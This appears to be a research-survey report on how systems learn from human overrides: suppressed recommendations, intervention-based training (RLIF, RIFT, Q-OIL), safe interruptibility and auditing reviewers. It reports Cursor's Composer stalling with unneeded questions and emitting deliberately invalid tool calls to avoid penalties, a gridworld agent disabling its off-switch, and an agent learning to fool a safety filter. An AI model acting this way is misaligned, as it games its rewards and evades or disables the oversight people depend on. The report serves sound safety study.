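When a system wrongly stops showing an output, people can no longer accept or override it, so the log contains no evidence of the mistake. Wrongly continuing to show an output is easier to detect, because people can keep overriding it until someone notices.

The mathematics of training makes recovery slow even before the model falls completely silent. In a simple version, where training adjusts the log-odds of showing a suggestion, the average size of each adjustment is proportional to

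*s*(1 − *s*)(*p* − 0.25).

Suppose a programming team used to reject a kind of suggestion but has changed its tools and would now accept it 60% of the time. If the model still shows the suggestion half the time, the expression is 0.0875. At 1% of the time, the expression is about 0.0035, so the model corrects itself 25 times more slowly. If the model never shows the suggestion, the expression is 0 and the model never adjusts to the change.

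Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem" and give a hypothetical medical case. An organisation has trained its clinicians to send too few patients to a cardiologist, so they override recommendations to refer. The system learns to make fewer of these recommendations and no longer flags the few patients who need a specialist. When those patients' heart failure gets worse, their records show the deterioration but not that the system would once have recommended a referral.

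By the usual measures, this failure would look like progress. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are cardiology referrals. Clinicians override 80 of the referrals and 45 of the other 900 recommendations, an override rate of 12.5%. Once the referrals disappear, the rate falls to 5%. The reward model would also predict clinicians' responses more accurately, because the cases would no longer include the disputed referrals.

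Giving skilled clinicians more weight would not help if they had learned the same habit, and could even make the suppression happen sooner.

The feedback loop can get stronger if developers record a hidden output as one that the user ignored. When the filter hides a reminder, the clinician's lack of response is then counted as a rejection, which lowers the filter's estimate of the clinician's interest. Developers should record "not shown" as a separate response and leave it out of the labels. Sometimes they can still get evidence about hidden outputs from another source. For example, clinicians in New York could order the shingles vaccine without a reminder, so the hospital could still identify some cases where a hidden reminder would have been relevant.

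JetBrains has to deal with the missing responses whenever it trains a new filter. To get an unbiased set of acceptances and rejections, it has to switch off the existing filters, which makes the product noticeably worse for users. It therefore has much less data for training the filter that judges finished suggestions. De Moor and colleagues think this may be why that filter was less useful in some tests than the model that decides in advance whether to generate a suggestion, even though the filter has more information.

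How much a system hides by mistake can vary widely. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulated a recommendation system that repeatedly retrained on users' responses to the items it had chosen to show. It measured the system's "blind spot", the share of relevant items that the system rated as probably irrelevant and would therefore risk hiding. The blind spot was 4% with artificial data and 75% with real ratings. The users were simulated, and the system was a recommender, so neither figure can be used to predict the blind spot in a hospital or a code editor. A developer who looked only at the displayed items could not tell whether the blind spot was small or large.

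### Showing a random share of hidden outputs

The most direct remedy is to show a small random share of the outputs that the system would normally hide. When the system decides what to show, it must record each output's probability of being shown. Analysts can then weight each response by the inverse of that probability. A response to an output that had a 5% chance of being shown counts 20 times, because it also represents about 19 similar outputs that nobody saw.

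In an invented example, a coding tool considers 10,000 suggestions. It shows all 6,000 with high scores and a random 5% of the 4,000 with low scores.

| Invented example | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suggestions considered | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of display | 100% | 5% | |
| Shown | 6,000 | 200 | 6,200 |
| Accepted | 2,400 | 30 | 2,430 |
| Weight per response | 1 | 20 | |
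| Weighted acceptances | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |

The raw acceptance rate is 39% (2,430 of 6,200). The weighted rate, which estimates acceptance if the tool showed every suggestion, is 30% (3,000 of 10,000). Programmers would accept about 600 of the low-scoring suggestions, or 15%, so hiding them as a group is correct under the 25% rule.

The filter may still be wrong about some low-scoring suggestions. Suppose 20 of the 200 in the random sample concerned database code, and programmers accepted 12 of those. That 60% acceptance rate suggests that the filter scores database suggestions too low, perhaps because the team used to work on something else. Without the random sample, the developers would have had no responses to low-scoring database suggestions.

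Small samples make these estimates rough. The 30 acceptances are consistent with about 400 to 800 in the full group of 4,000. With a 1% chance of display, there would be only about 40 responses and each would count 100 times, so one programmer pressing Tab by accident would add 100 acceptances to the estimate. With a chance of zero, there would be no responses to weight. Developers who use this method must therefore give every kind of output some minimum chance of appearing, and a model trained to withhold one kind entirely no longer meets that condition.

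The estimate also rests on the doubtful assumption that people respond to an occasional low-scoring suggestion as they would if such suggestions were common. At JetBrains, a model set to block about 20% of requests reduced suggestions generated per user by only 13.8%, because users changed how they worked and created more opportunities for suggestions. Programmers who get used to a tool that makes fewer suggestions might also read each one more carefully.

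Weighting corrects for which outputs people saw, but not for how they judged them. Clinicians who reject a good recommendation because they lack the skill to follow it will still reject it when it is shown at random, so these responses need adjudication too.

### Where random display is unacceptable

In a code editor, the random sample takes little time. The 170 rejections in the example might take programmers three seconds each, or less than nine minutes in total. A random sample of hidden vaccine reminders would take similarly little time.

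The harm is greater when an operator may act on a bad output without checking it. If a hospital showed clinicians 200 drug recommendations that its system had rated unsuitable, and they accepted 10% without reading them, 20 patients could get the wrong drug. In immigration enforcement or child welfare, a poor recommendation may take an official a minute to read, but it could lead to an investigation of the family it concerns. The people affected have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and most would gain nothing from a better model.

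Random display is also wrong when developers removed an output because it was dangerous or unlawful. A hospital shouldn't bring back a recommendation for a drug that regulators have withdrawn to see whether doctors still reject it, or randomly hide warnings about potentially fatal allergies to find out which ones doctors need. The New York researchers could justify hiding a vaccine reminder in alternate weeks because a patient who misses the vaccine at one visit can usually get it at the next. It would be safer to exempt all of the most serious warnings from suppression, much as the same researchers did with first visits.

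### Auditing what the system has stopped saying

Organisations can learn about hidden outputs without showing them to the people making the decision. A pharmacist could review a random sample of hidden drug alerts after the prescriptions had gone through, and the organisation could then use the same inverse weights to estimate how many of all the hidden alerts mattered. A careful review takes longer per case than waiting for a doctor's click, but it is better evidence. The pharmacist should see the sample soon enough to contact the doctor if an alert turns out to be serious.

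Poly and colleagues propose that hospitals record every silenced alert and email each physician a weekly report of them. The report might come too late for a patient who has already taken the drug, and busy physicians could ignore it as easily as the original alert, but it would at least list what the system hid. Mozannar and colleagues suggest giving programmers a keyboard shortcut to reveal hidden suggestions. Programmers' responses to those suggestions would be useful but not a random sample, because they would use the shortcut mainly when they expected to want the suggestion.

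For clinical systems, Singh and colleagues recommend periodically bringing back recommendations that the model now rates as unlikely and checking them against cases set aside for validation. They also recommend comparing the system's advice with guidelines and monitoring which recommendations it has stopped making. One way to find these dropped recommendations is to run the same old cases through successive versions of the model. If last year's version recommended a cardiology referral in 100 of 10,000 cases and the current one in 8, reviewers can read the charts where the referral disappeared and judge whether those patients needed it.

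This comparison is particularly important for models trained not to make suggestions that people are likely to reject. A filter on finished outputs can store the ones it hides for a later audit, but these models don't generate the unwanted suggestions at all. Their developers have to keep older versions to have a record of what the system used to suggest.

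## Agents trained to avoid human intervention

Training can teach a coding agent to avoid work that people might reject, even though the agent has to respond when a programmer asks it to change a program. Cursor discovered this with Composer, its coding agent, which it retrains every few hours on users' responses. Cursor tests each new version before releasing it.

Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. If users would keep a difficult edit 40% of the time, attempting it earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request was clear.

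Cursor Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing nothing, but a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. A programmer who asks Composer for an edit and gets an unnecessary question has to answer it and wait again. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. The developers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise Composer's behaviour, though they don't give the new formula.

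Composer also learned to avoid penalties through its tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any record with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Under the same invented rewards, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, so training would make real attempts less likely. Invalid calls would then become more likely, even though no record rewarded them, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. Each would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for a real attempt.

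Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Retraining raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Like the acceptance rate of a filtered tool, the rate at which edits stay in the code can also rise because the agent avoids hard edits, even if users end up with fewer useful ones.

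### What a discarded record teaches

Cursor probably meant the discarded records to have no effect on training, but leaving them out created an incentive. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an earlier, theoretical example in which the agent doesn't need to trigger the deletion on purpose. One route has an average reward of 1/2 and another has an average reward of 1/3, ignoring a small discount for delay. The second route sometimes leads to a state where a person always intervenes, and otherwise gives a reward of 2/3. If developers delete every run that includes an intervention, the only runs left from the second route are those with a reward of 2/3, so it looks better than the first. The agent starts taking it, and people have to intervene more often.

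Discarding records from training is safe only if the agent's behaviour does not affect which records are discarded. Singh and colleagues propose leaving out "workflow" overrides, such as those by clinicians who had no time to act on the advice, but the system itself can cause these overrides. If its recommendations are so long that clinicians run out of time to read them, the overrides are evidence of a fault in the system, and leaving them out hides that fault.

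### Treating every intervention as a penalty

Developers can instead keep the interventions and train the agent to avoid them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so nobody has to write a reward for the task itself.

The usual alternative is to have the robot imitate the person's corrections, which works badly if the corrections are poor. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Noticing a mistake is also often easier than correcting it well.

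RLIF can teach the car to act earlier because it estimates a *value* for each action, which is the total reward expected to follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, an action that leads to an intervention ten steps later has a value of about −0.9. RLIF therefore penalizes the earlier decisions that caused the trouble as well as the last action before the intervention.

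Training an agent to avoid intervention, as RLIF does, works only if people are more likely to intervene when the agent has acted badly. In simulations, Luo and colleagues compared a supervisor who usually intervened when the agent's action was clearly worse than what the supervisor would have done with one who intervened at random. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, with scores set so that a reference expert gets 100, RLIF averaged 78 with the first supervisor and 35 with the second. HG-DAgger, a method that imitates corrections, averaged 54. RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was largest when the corrections were worst. With an expert who could reach only about 10% of the reference score, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger scored 29.

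The researchers also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth with 95% success.

### Many ways to avoid an intervention

Any policy that never provokes an intervention earns a total reward of 0, the highest possible under RLIF, even if it never does the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground.

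The paper explains the problem geometrically. It describes each policy by how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The set of all achievable descriptions forms a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides like a cut gem, though usually with far more than three dimensions. If *d*(*s*, *a*) is the frequency of action *a* in situation *s*, and *φ*(*s*, *a*) is the chance that the supervisor intervenes there, then the intervention rate is

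Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) *φ*(*s*, *a*).

This is a weighted sum, so the policies with the lowest rate always form a corner, an edge or a flat side of the shape. The paper calls this set the *minimal-intervention face*.

In a simple example, a lander can only land gently, hover or descend too fast. Every policy is a mix of these three choices, so the policies form a triangle with one choice at each corner. If the supervisor stops only fast descents, the best policies are all those on the edge between landing and hovering. If the supervisor also stops hovering, the only best policy is the corner where the lander always lands gently.

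The *informativeness* of the supervisor's interventions depends on how much the policies on this face differ in how well they do the task. If *r* is the true reward, the paper measures the largest gap between any two of them:

max Σ [*d*(*s*, *a*) − *d*′(*s*, *a*)] *r*(*s*, *a*).

A small gap means that the interventions are informative, because every policy that avoids them performs nearly as well as the best such policy. If landing is worth 100 and hovering is worth 0, the gap is 100 when the supervisor stops only fast descents, because an agent can hover without being stopped, and 0 when the supervisor also stops hovering. Supervisors who step in only to prevent accidents usually leave a large gap, because many policies avoid accidents without accomplishing the task.

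### Staying close to an earlier policy

When the gap is large, something other than the interventions has to select a policy. RLIF's training method favours randomness among equally good actions, which helps an agent explore but has nothing to do with landing. Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT that keeps the new policy close to a *prior policy*, an earlier version that already knows something about the task. It maximises

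−(interventions) − *ω* × (distance from the prior policy),

where *ω* is a small number that sets how much the distance matters. For a single decision, this makes the new probability of each action proportional to its old probability times exp(−*φ*/*ω*). In the table, the supervisor stops every fast descent and *ω* is 0.2.

| Invented example | Land gently | Hover | Descend too fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
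| Prior policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Avoid interventions, otherwise act randomly | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Avoid interventions, stay close to the prior | 74% | 25% | 1% |

The prior policy descended too fast most of the time, but it landed three times as often as it hovered, and RIFT keeps that ratio. If the prior had hovered three times as often as it landed, RIFT would have kept that ratio and landed only 25% of the time.

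The paper proves that the new policy will provoke no more interventions than the prior policy did, and fewer if the prior policy provoked more than necessary. It does not prove that the new policy will do the task better. It also shows that no rule for choosing among the policies on the face is right for every task, because some possible reward would always make another choice better.

In the experiments, a computer program acted as the supervisor. The table gives the share of successful landings in tests without the supervisor.

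| Behaviour of the simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intervenes immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good flights | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

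RLIF's results often varied between runs by 20 percentage points or more either way, so the differences within its column are rough. But RIFT was clearly better in every row except the one where the supervisor stopped nearly every good flight. Missed interventions do less damage than false ones because they only reduce the average penalty, while a false intervention ends the flight before the agent can learn from the rest of it.

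These conditions favour RIFT, because the researchers made the prior policies by imitating the same kind of expert that decided when to intervene. When they instead used a prior trained only to avoid interventions, it landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. No people took part as supervisors. The results were more encouraging when the supervisor also stopped some of the expert's own manoeuvres. RIFT then learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

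The paper also describes a technical mistake that resembles Cursor's discarded records. Software usually marks the end of a run as final, so the training method counts any later reward as zero. If a supervisor stops an agent that would have earned 1 point in each of its ten remaining steps, the agent loses 10 points, although nobody meant to penalise the stop. When the researchers removed the intervention penalty but kept this marking, the agent still learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to record the run as cut short and include the estimated value of the remaining steps.

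### When people actually intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that real supervisors do not behave like simulated ones. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

The researchers judged these steps using value estimates from a separate reference policy, trained to do each task well. The robot's latest action looked about equally good whether or not the person then took over. People tended to intervene after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal, so its progress over the preceding steps was more informative.

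RLIF assigns the whole −1 penalty to the last step before an intervention. If people intervene because the robot has stalled, that step may be no worse than the ones before it, so the method needs many examples to identify where the trouble began. The robot can still learn, but probably more slowly. In a later test, four people supervised robots trained with six methods, and the robots using RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. This conflicts with RLIF's earlier success on the real robot arm, perhaps because the tasks were different or the earlier supervisor intervened more consistently.

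A simple model based on progress predicted interventions better than one based on the latest action, but neither was accurate. The progress model identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. The action model identified 45% of the steps, and 11% of the interventions it predicted happened. People evidently also respond to things that neither model measures.

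The corrections were useful but often poor. On average, the task would have taken 3.16 times as long to finish after a person's correction as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations that people gave from the start of a task. The human action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant, but 30.1% of corrections moved the robot further from success. These figures rely on the reference policy's estimates, which may undervalue a good approach that it never learned. Some corrections also followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

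### A bonus that stays where it belongs

Q-OIL uses human corrections to guide what the robot tries. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each step that a person controlled, so the robot explores similar actions and learns whether they work. It also mildly encourages the robot to imitate the corrections. Unlike RLIF, it needs a reward for finishing the task.

A bonus for corrected steps can spread back to earlier steps, just as RLIF's penalty does. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, each corrected step earns a bonus of 0.1, and rewards lose 1% of their value for each step of delay. Twenty corrected steps are then worth about 1.8, more than finishing. The robot would learn to get stuck, because the actions that left it stuck would look valuable for bringing a person in to help.

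Q-OIL prevents this with two *critics*, models that estimate the value of actions. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, while the optimistic critic also learns from the bonus. If *γ* is the discount for delay, their targets are

task critic: reward + *γ* × (task critic's value of the next step)

optimistic critic: reward + bonus + *γ* × (task critic's value of the next step).

The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic critic. But both critics take the value of the next step from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus, so the bonus counts only for the corrected step. In simulations, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable as the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

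On three tasks with a real robot arm, the researchers report that Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the alternatives, with about 30% less human effort. In a harder test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after training with Q-OIL and in none after training with the best alternative. The supervisor took over 17 times during training with Q-OIL, compared with 36 times with the alternative. The tests on the single-armed robot used only one supervisor, so they don't show how well the method handles differences between people.

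### Neither seeking nor avoiding interruption

Q-OIL's designers had to stop a robot from seeking interventions, while RLIF trains a robot to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong aim for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids *interruptions*, their term for temporary takeovers.

In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. Fetching boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the owner wanted it to go out whenever possible and the rain wasn't its fault.

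A policy is *safely interruptible* if, after enough learning, it chooses the actions that would be best without further interruptions. To make this possible, Orseau and Armstrong make the interruption look like the agent's own behaviour. Software temporarily replaces the robot's policy with one that walks it back inside, instead of a person carrying it. The training method can then attribute the lost reward to walking back, and going outside keeps its full value.

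Whether it does so depends on how the method calculates value. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods that estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action:

Q-learning: reward + *γ* × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + *γ* × (value of the next action actually taken).

Ignoring discounting, once the robot is outside, fetching a box is worth 1 and walking back is worth 0, and the software makes it walk back half the time. Q-learning values going outside at 1 because the best next action is still to fetch a box. Sarsa values it at 0.5, the average of what actually happened, so the robot stays indoors, which is worth 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also give a simple fix for Sarsa, which is to calculate its value from an action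 the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the interruption imposed.

*Policy gradient* methods, which make actions more likely when high rewards follow them, have the same problem as Sarsa. Trips outside would earn 0.5 on average, so training would make them less likely than staying indoors. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) note in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that a simple change can sometimes make such methods safely interruptible, but Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether this is possible for all methods that search directly for a policy.

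Leike and colleagues built a small test in which an agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being switched off. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the switch. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. If it is switched off, it keeps losing a point per step until step 100. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour makes it 16, the agent scores −30 on average by going straight and 34 by pressing the button, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

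Q-learning's guarantee doesn't cover this test, because the interruption freezes the agent in place instead of substituting another action. The researchers tried two more advanced methods, one of them based on Q-learning, on a group of tasks that included this one. Neither did well on the safety scores, which the agents couldn't see.

### Avoiding the supervisor or fooling the supervisor

Whether a method ignores interruptions depends on which next action it assumes. Experts initially attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning's ability to learn about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this ability is not the deciding factor, since the repaired version of Sarsa learns only about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

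| Training method | What it assumes will happen next | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | To ignore interventions |
| Repaired Sarsa | An action from its own policy | To ignore interventions |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Whatever action people allow | To avoid supervised places or disable the switch |
| Methods that compare only total rewards | Nothing in particular | The same, and to disguise actions so that people allow them |

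The last row includes evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep those that score well. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which developers put a trained filter in front of an agent to block dangerous actions. The agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter. A person who approves an agent's plans plays a similar role, and an agent could in principle learn to write plans that look safer than they are.

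Indifference also has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores every change to its actions will also ignore damage to its own motors, because a broken motor changes its actions just as a supervisor does.

### Learning from a stop without resisting it

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so an interruption gives the agent no new information about the task. RLIF assumes that there is no task reward, so the agent has to learn the task entirely from interruptions. In most real deployments, the reward covers part of what people want, and only some interventions contain new information. Users of Claude Code, for example, sometimes interrupted it simply because they had changed their minds.

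Suppose the warehouse robot's reward doesn't account for people, and a supervisor stops it whenever it gets too close to a colleague. A robot indifferent to being stopped would keep walking towards colleagues, and the supervisor would have to keep stopping it. The supervisor would still have control, but the robot would never learn from the stops.

Penalizing a robot each time a supervisor stops it would let it learn from the stops, but it could learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a shortcut past the staff saves time worth 1 point, each stop subtracts 3 points, and a longer, empty route scores 0. In an aisle where the supervisor stops the robot half the time, the shortcut scores −0.5 on average, so the robot learns to take the long route. In an aisle the supervisor can hardly see, the chance of a stop is only 10% and the shortcut averages 0.7. The robot would therefore learn to take the shortcut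 where it is most likely to hurt somebody without anyone intervening.

Developers can reduce this conflict by penalising the behaviour and leaving the stop neutral. If sensors or later reviewers identify every close approach, the robot loses the same 3 points whether or not a supervisor was watching, so it gains nothing by avoiding supervision. Developers can still learn from the stop that their reward left something out. But they need to know why the supervisor intervened, and they have to find close approaches in the runs that nobody stopped. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a subtle bug or a misleading summary, which is much harder to detect automatically.

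### How far the theorem applies to current agents

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that never stops trying every action in every situation. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that people can interrupt independently, and it also requires conditions on exploration. A coding agent may never see exactly the same project twice, so it can't meet these conditions. The guarantee also covers only long-run behavior, so an agent could avoid interruptions for a long time before it applies.

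The proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes so that the agent can explore enough. In one schedule that meets this requirement, the agent may ignore the button 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000. Developers can choose a constant that makes these failures rarer, but the agent then explores less in the situations where people interrupt it. Few people would accept a button designed to fail sometimes on a machine that could injure someone.

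Composer is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Cursor trains each version on data from the same version, or nearly the same version, and rewards it according to users' responses. This teaches the model to avoid dissatisfied messages rather than be indifferent to them. Orseau and Armstrong's method also relies on making an interruption look like the agent's own choice, but a user's objection usually appears in the conversation as text, which a language model can see and respond to.

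"Safely Interruptible Agents" offers some evidence that a highly capable agent need not resist being stopped. It proves that an idealised agent able to learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible, in the weaker sense that its average loss shrinks to zero over time. No real computer could run this agent, so the proof shows that great ability and indifference to interruption are compatible, but not that current training methods produce both.

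Without a guarantee, developers have to test for avoidance directly. They can give an agent the same tasks with and without a supervisor who can stop it, and check whether it chooses different routes, asks more questions or writes different summaries. This test can miss an agent that behaves differently only in situations the developers didn't think to include.

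## Using disagreement to check the system and its reviewers

An agent that has learned to avoid intervention can have as few overrides in its log as one that rarely makes mistakes. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, even if reviewers adjudicate every override.

System A is the invented system that got 800 of 10,000 cases wrong. A second invented system, System B, got only 300 wrong. Its operators caught all 300 errors but also overrode 200 correct outputs.

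| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Overrides that caught an error | 300 | 300 |
| Errors that operators accepted | 500 | 0 |
| Wrong final answers, if each case has two possible answers | 700 | 200 |

An organisation that reviews only overrides knows only the figures in the first three rows, which are the same in every column. From these it can work out that the system made between 300 and 9,800 errors. The upper figure assumes that every accepted output was wrong.

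Tracking the override rate over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose System A's rate falls from 5% to 3.6%. The cause could be a new version that makes half as many errors, or operators checking 28% fewer of the old version's outputs. Missed errors would fall from 500 to 250 with the new version but rise to about 585 with less checking.

### Sampling the acceptances

An organisation can estimate how many accepted outputs were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. A sample of 400 from System A's 9,500 acceptances would contain about 21 errors, or 5.25%, which implies about 500 errors among all the acceptances. Adding the 300 errors that operators caught gives a total of about 800, or 8% of the 10,000 cases.

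By chance, the sample could have a higher or lower error rate than the acceptances as a whole. The 95% interval runs from about 290 to 710 hidden errors, which puts the total error rate at roughly 6% to 10% and the share of errors that operators caught at 30% to 51%. A sample of 400 from System B would contain no errors, so the organisation could be 95% confident that at most about 70 acceptances were wrong. System B's total error rate would then be at most 3.7%, so sampling distinguishes two systems whose logs look the same.

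Reviewing 400 cases at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours and can still miss rare errors. If one acceptance in 1,000 is wrong, the sample has a 67% chance of containing no errors.

Reviewers can find more errors by sampling more heavily where they expect them. Suppose operators accepted 1,500 of System A's outputs within two seconds, and 300 of those were wrong, while their other 8,000 acceptances included 200 errors. A sample of 200 from each group would contain about 45 errors, giving developers more examples to study than the 21 or so expected in a random sample of 400 from all acceptances. But to estimate the total number of hidden errors, the organisation must scale up the results from each group separately. Treating the 400 outputs as one random sample would give an estimate of about 1,070, more than twice the true number.

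Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when system errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, they will report about eight errors in System B's sample, which has none, and that would imply 190 hidden errors. A second reviewer can check the apparent errors with little work, but must also recheck some of the approved cases to find errors the first reviewer missed.

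### Planted errors

An organisation can measure operators' attention directly by showing them outputs it knows are wrong, as the Clover study did with programming students. Suppose it plants 100 errors among System A's outputs and operators catch 38. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 300 they caught imply about 790 real errors in total. The 95% interval is about 630 to 1,050, nearly as precise as the estimate from 400 reviewed acceptances, and nobody has to decide whether the planted outputs are wrong.

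The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. If the planted errors are more obvious and operators catch 75 of them, the estimate falls to 400, half the true number. Developers can reduce this problem by reusing errors the system has made before, but the errors they know about are mostly the ones somebody noticed.

The tests can also change how people work. In a system that makes only 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, 100 planted errors would outnumber the real ones by ten to one. Operators might then check more carefully. That could make the system safer, but the measured catch rate would no longer reflect how well operators catch errors in ordinary work, and they might check less once the tests stopped.

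Errors planted to test reviewers need a safeguard in case a reviewer accepts them. A coding tool can undo a planted line before it reaches the finished program, but a wrong drug recommendation for a real patient could cause harm if the safeguard fails. A hospital should instead use old or fictional cases in a separate exercise, even though clinicians may recognise it as a test. Staff should also know that tests happen, because people who discover secret tests may start treating every strange output as a trick.

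### Deciding before seeing the output

A *blind decision* is one a person makes before seeing the system's output. Comparing it with the final decision shows what the output changed. In the table, operators make blind decisions in 1,000 randomly chosen System A cases, then see the output and decide whether to accept it.

| Invented example | Cases | After seeing the output | Wrong final answers |
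|---|---:|---|---:|
| Operator and system both right | 830 | Accept all | 0 |
| Operator wrong, system right | 90 | Accept 70, override 20 | 20 |
| Operator right, system wrong | 50 | Accept 20, override 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 30 | Accept all | 30 |

Working alone, the operators would have made 120 errors and the system 80, but together they made 70. An ordinary log would show 50 overrides and 950 acceptances, but the operators changed their minds in only 90 of those acceptances.

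The blind answers also divide the 50 missed errors into two groups that need different remedies. In 30 cases, the operator would have been wrong anyway, so more information or training might help. In the other 20, the operator had the right answer but accepted the system's wrong one. The organisation might reduce those errors by changing how the system displays its confidence, or by making it easier for staff to disagree.

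Blind decisions slow operators down, because they must do the whole task before they get any help. Writing down an answer can also make someone less willing to change it, so the output may have less influence in the test than in ordinary work. Having a second person give the blind answer avoids this effect. But two people can disagree for reasons unrelated to the system, so the organisation needs enough cases to average out those differences.

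### Splitting the override rate

A single override rate can hide differences between operators, but when each operator has few overrides, chance can make equally careful operators look different. If 50 such operators each handle 200 of the 10,000 outputs, they will override 10 each on average. Chance alone would typically leave one operator with about 4 overrides and another with about 17, so a manager who disciplined the first and praised the second would be responding to noise.

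Larger gaps between reviewers' override rates can also arise because they handle different cases. A specialist who receives all the complicated files may override more often because the system does worse on them. Assigning cases randomly makes the comparison fairer, but checking a sample of each reviewer's acceptances and overrides is still necessary to tell good judgement from frequent disagreement.

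For the people whose cases operators decide, the direction of overrides matters as much as their frequency. Suppose a benefits system handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and staff override 5% of the outputs in each group.

| Invented example | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals changed to approvals | 40 | 10 |
| Approvals changed to refusals | 10 | 40 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
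| Net change in approvals | +30 | −30 |

Staff overrode the system at the same rate for both groups, but their overrides helped Group 1 and hurt Group 2. This difference doesn't prove discrimination, because the system may have treated Group 1 too harshly and Group 2 too leniently, with staff correcting both mistakes. To find out, reviewers would have to determine the correct outcomes of the cases, ideally without knowing each claimant's group. An organisation that compares many groups should also expect some large gaps by chance, and should check any it finds on new data.

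### How Colorado treats overrides as evidence

Regulators also want to know whether human review is real, and a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 makes this a legal question. The law covers automated tools used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, if their output "materially influences" the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gives the statutory definition, which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome.

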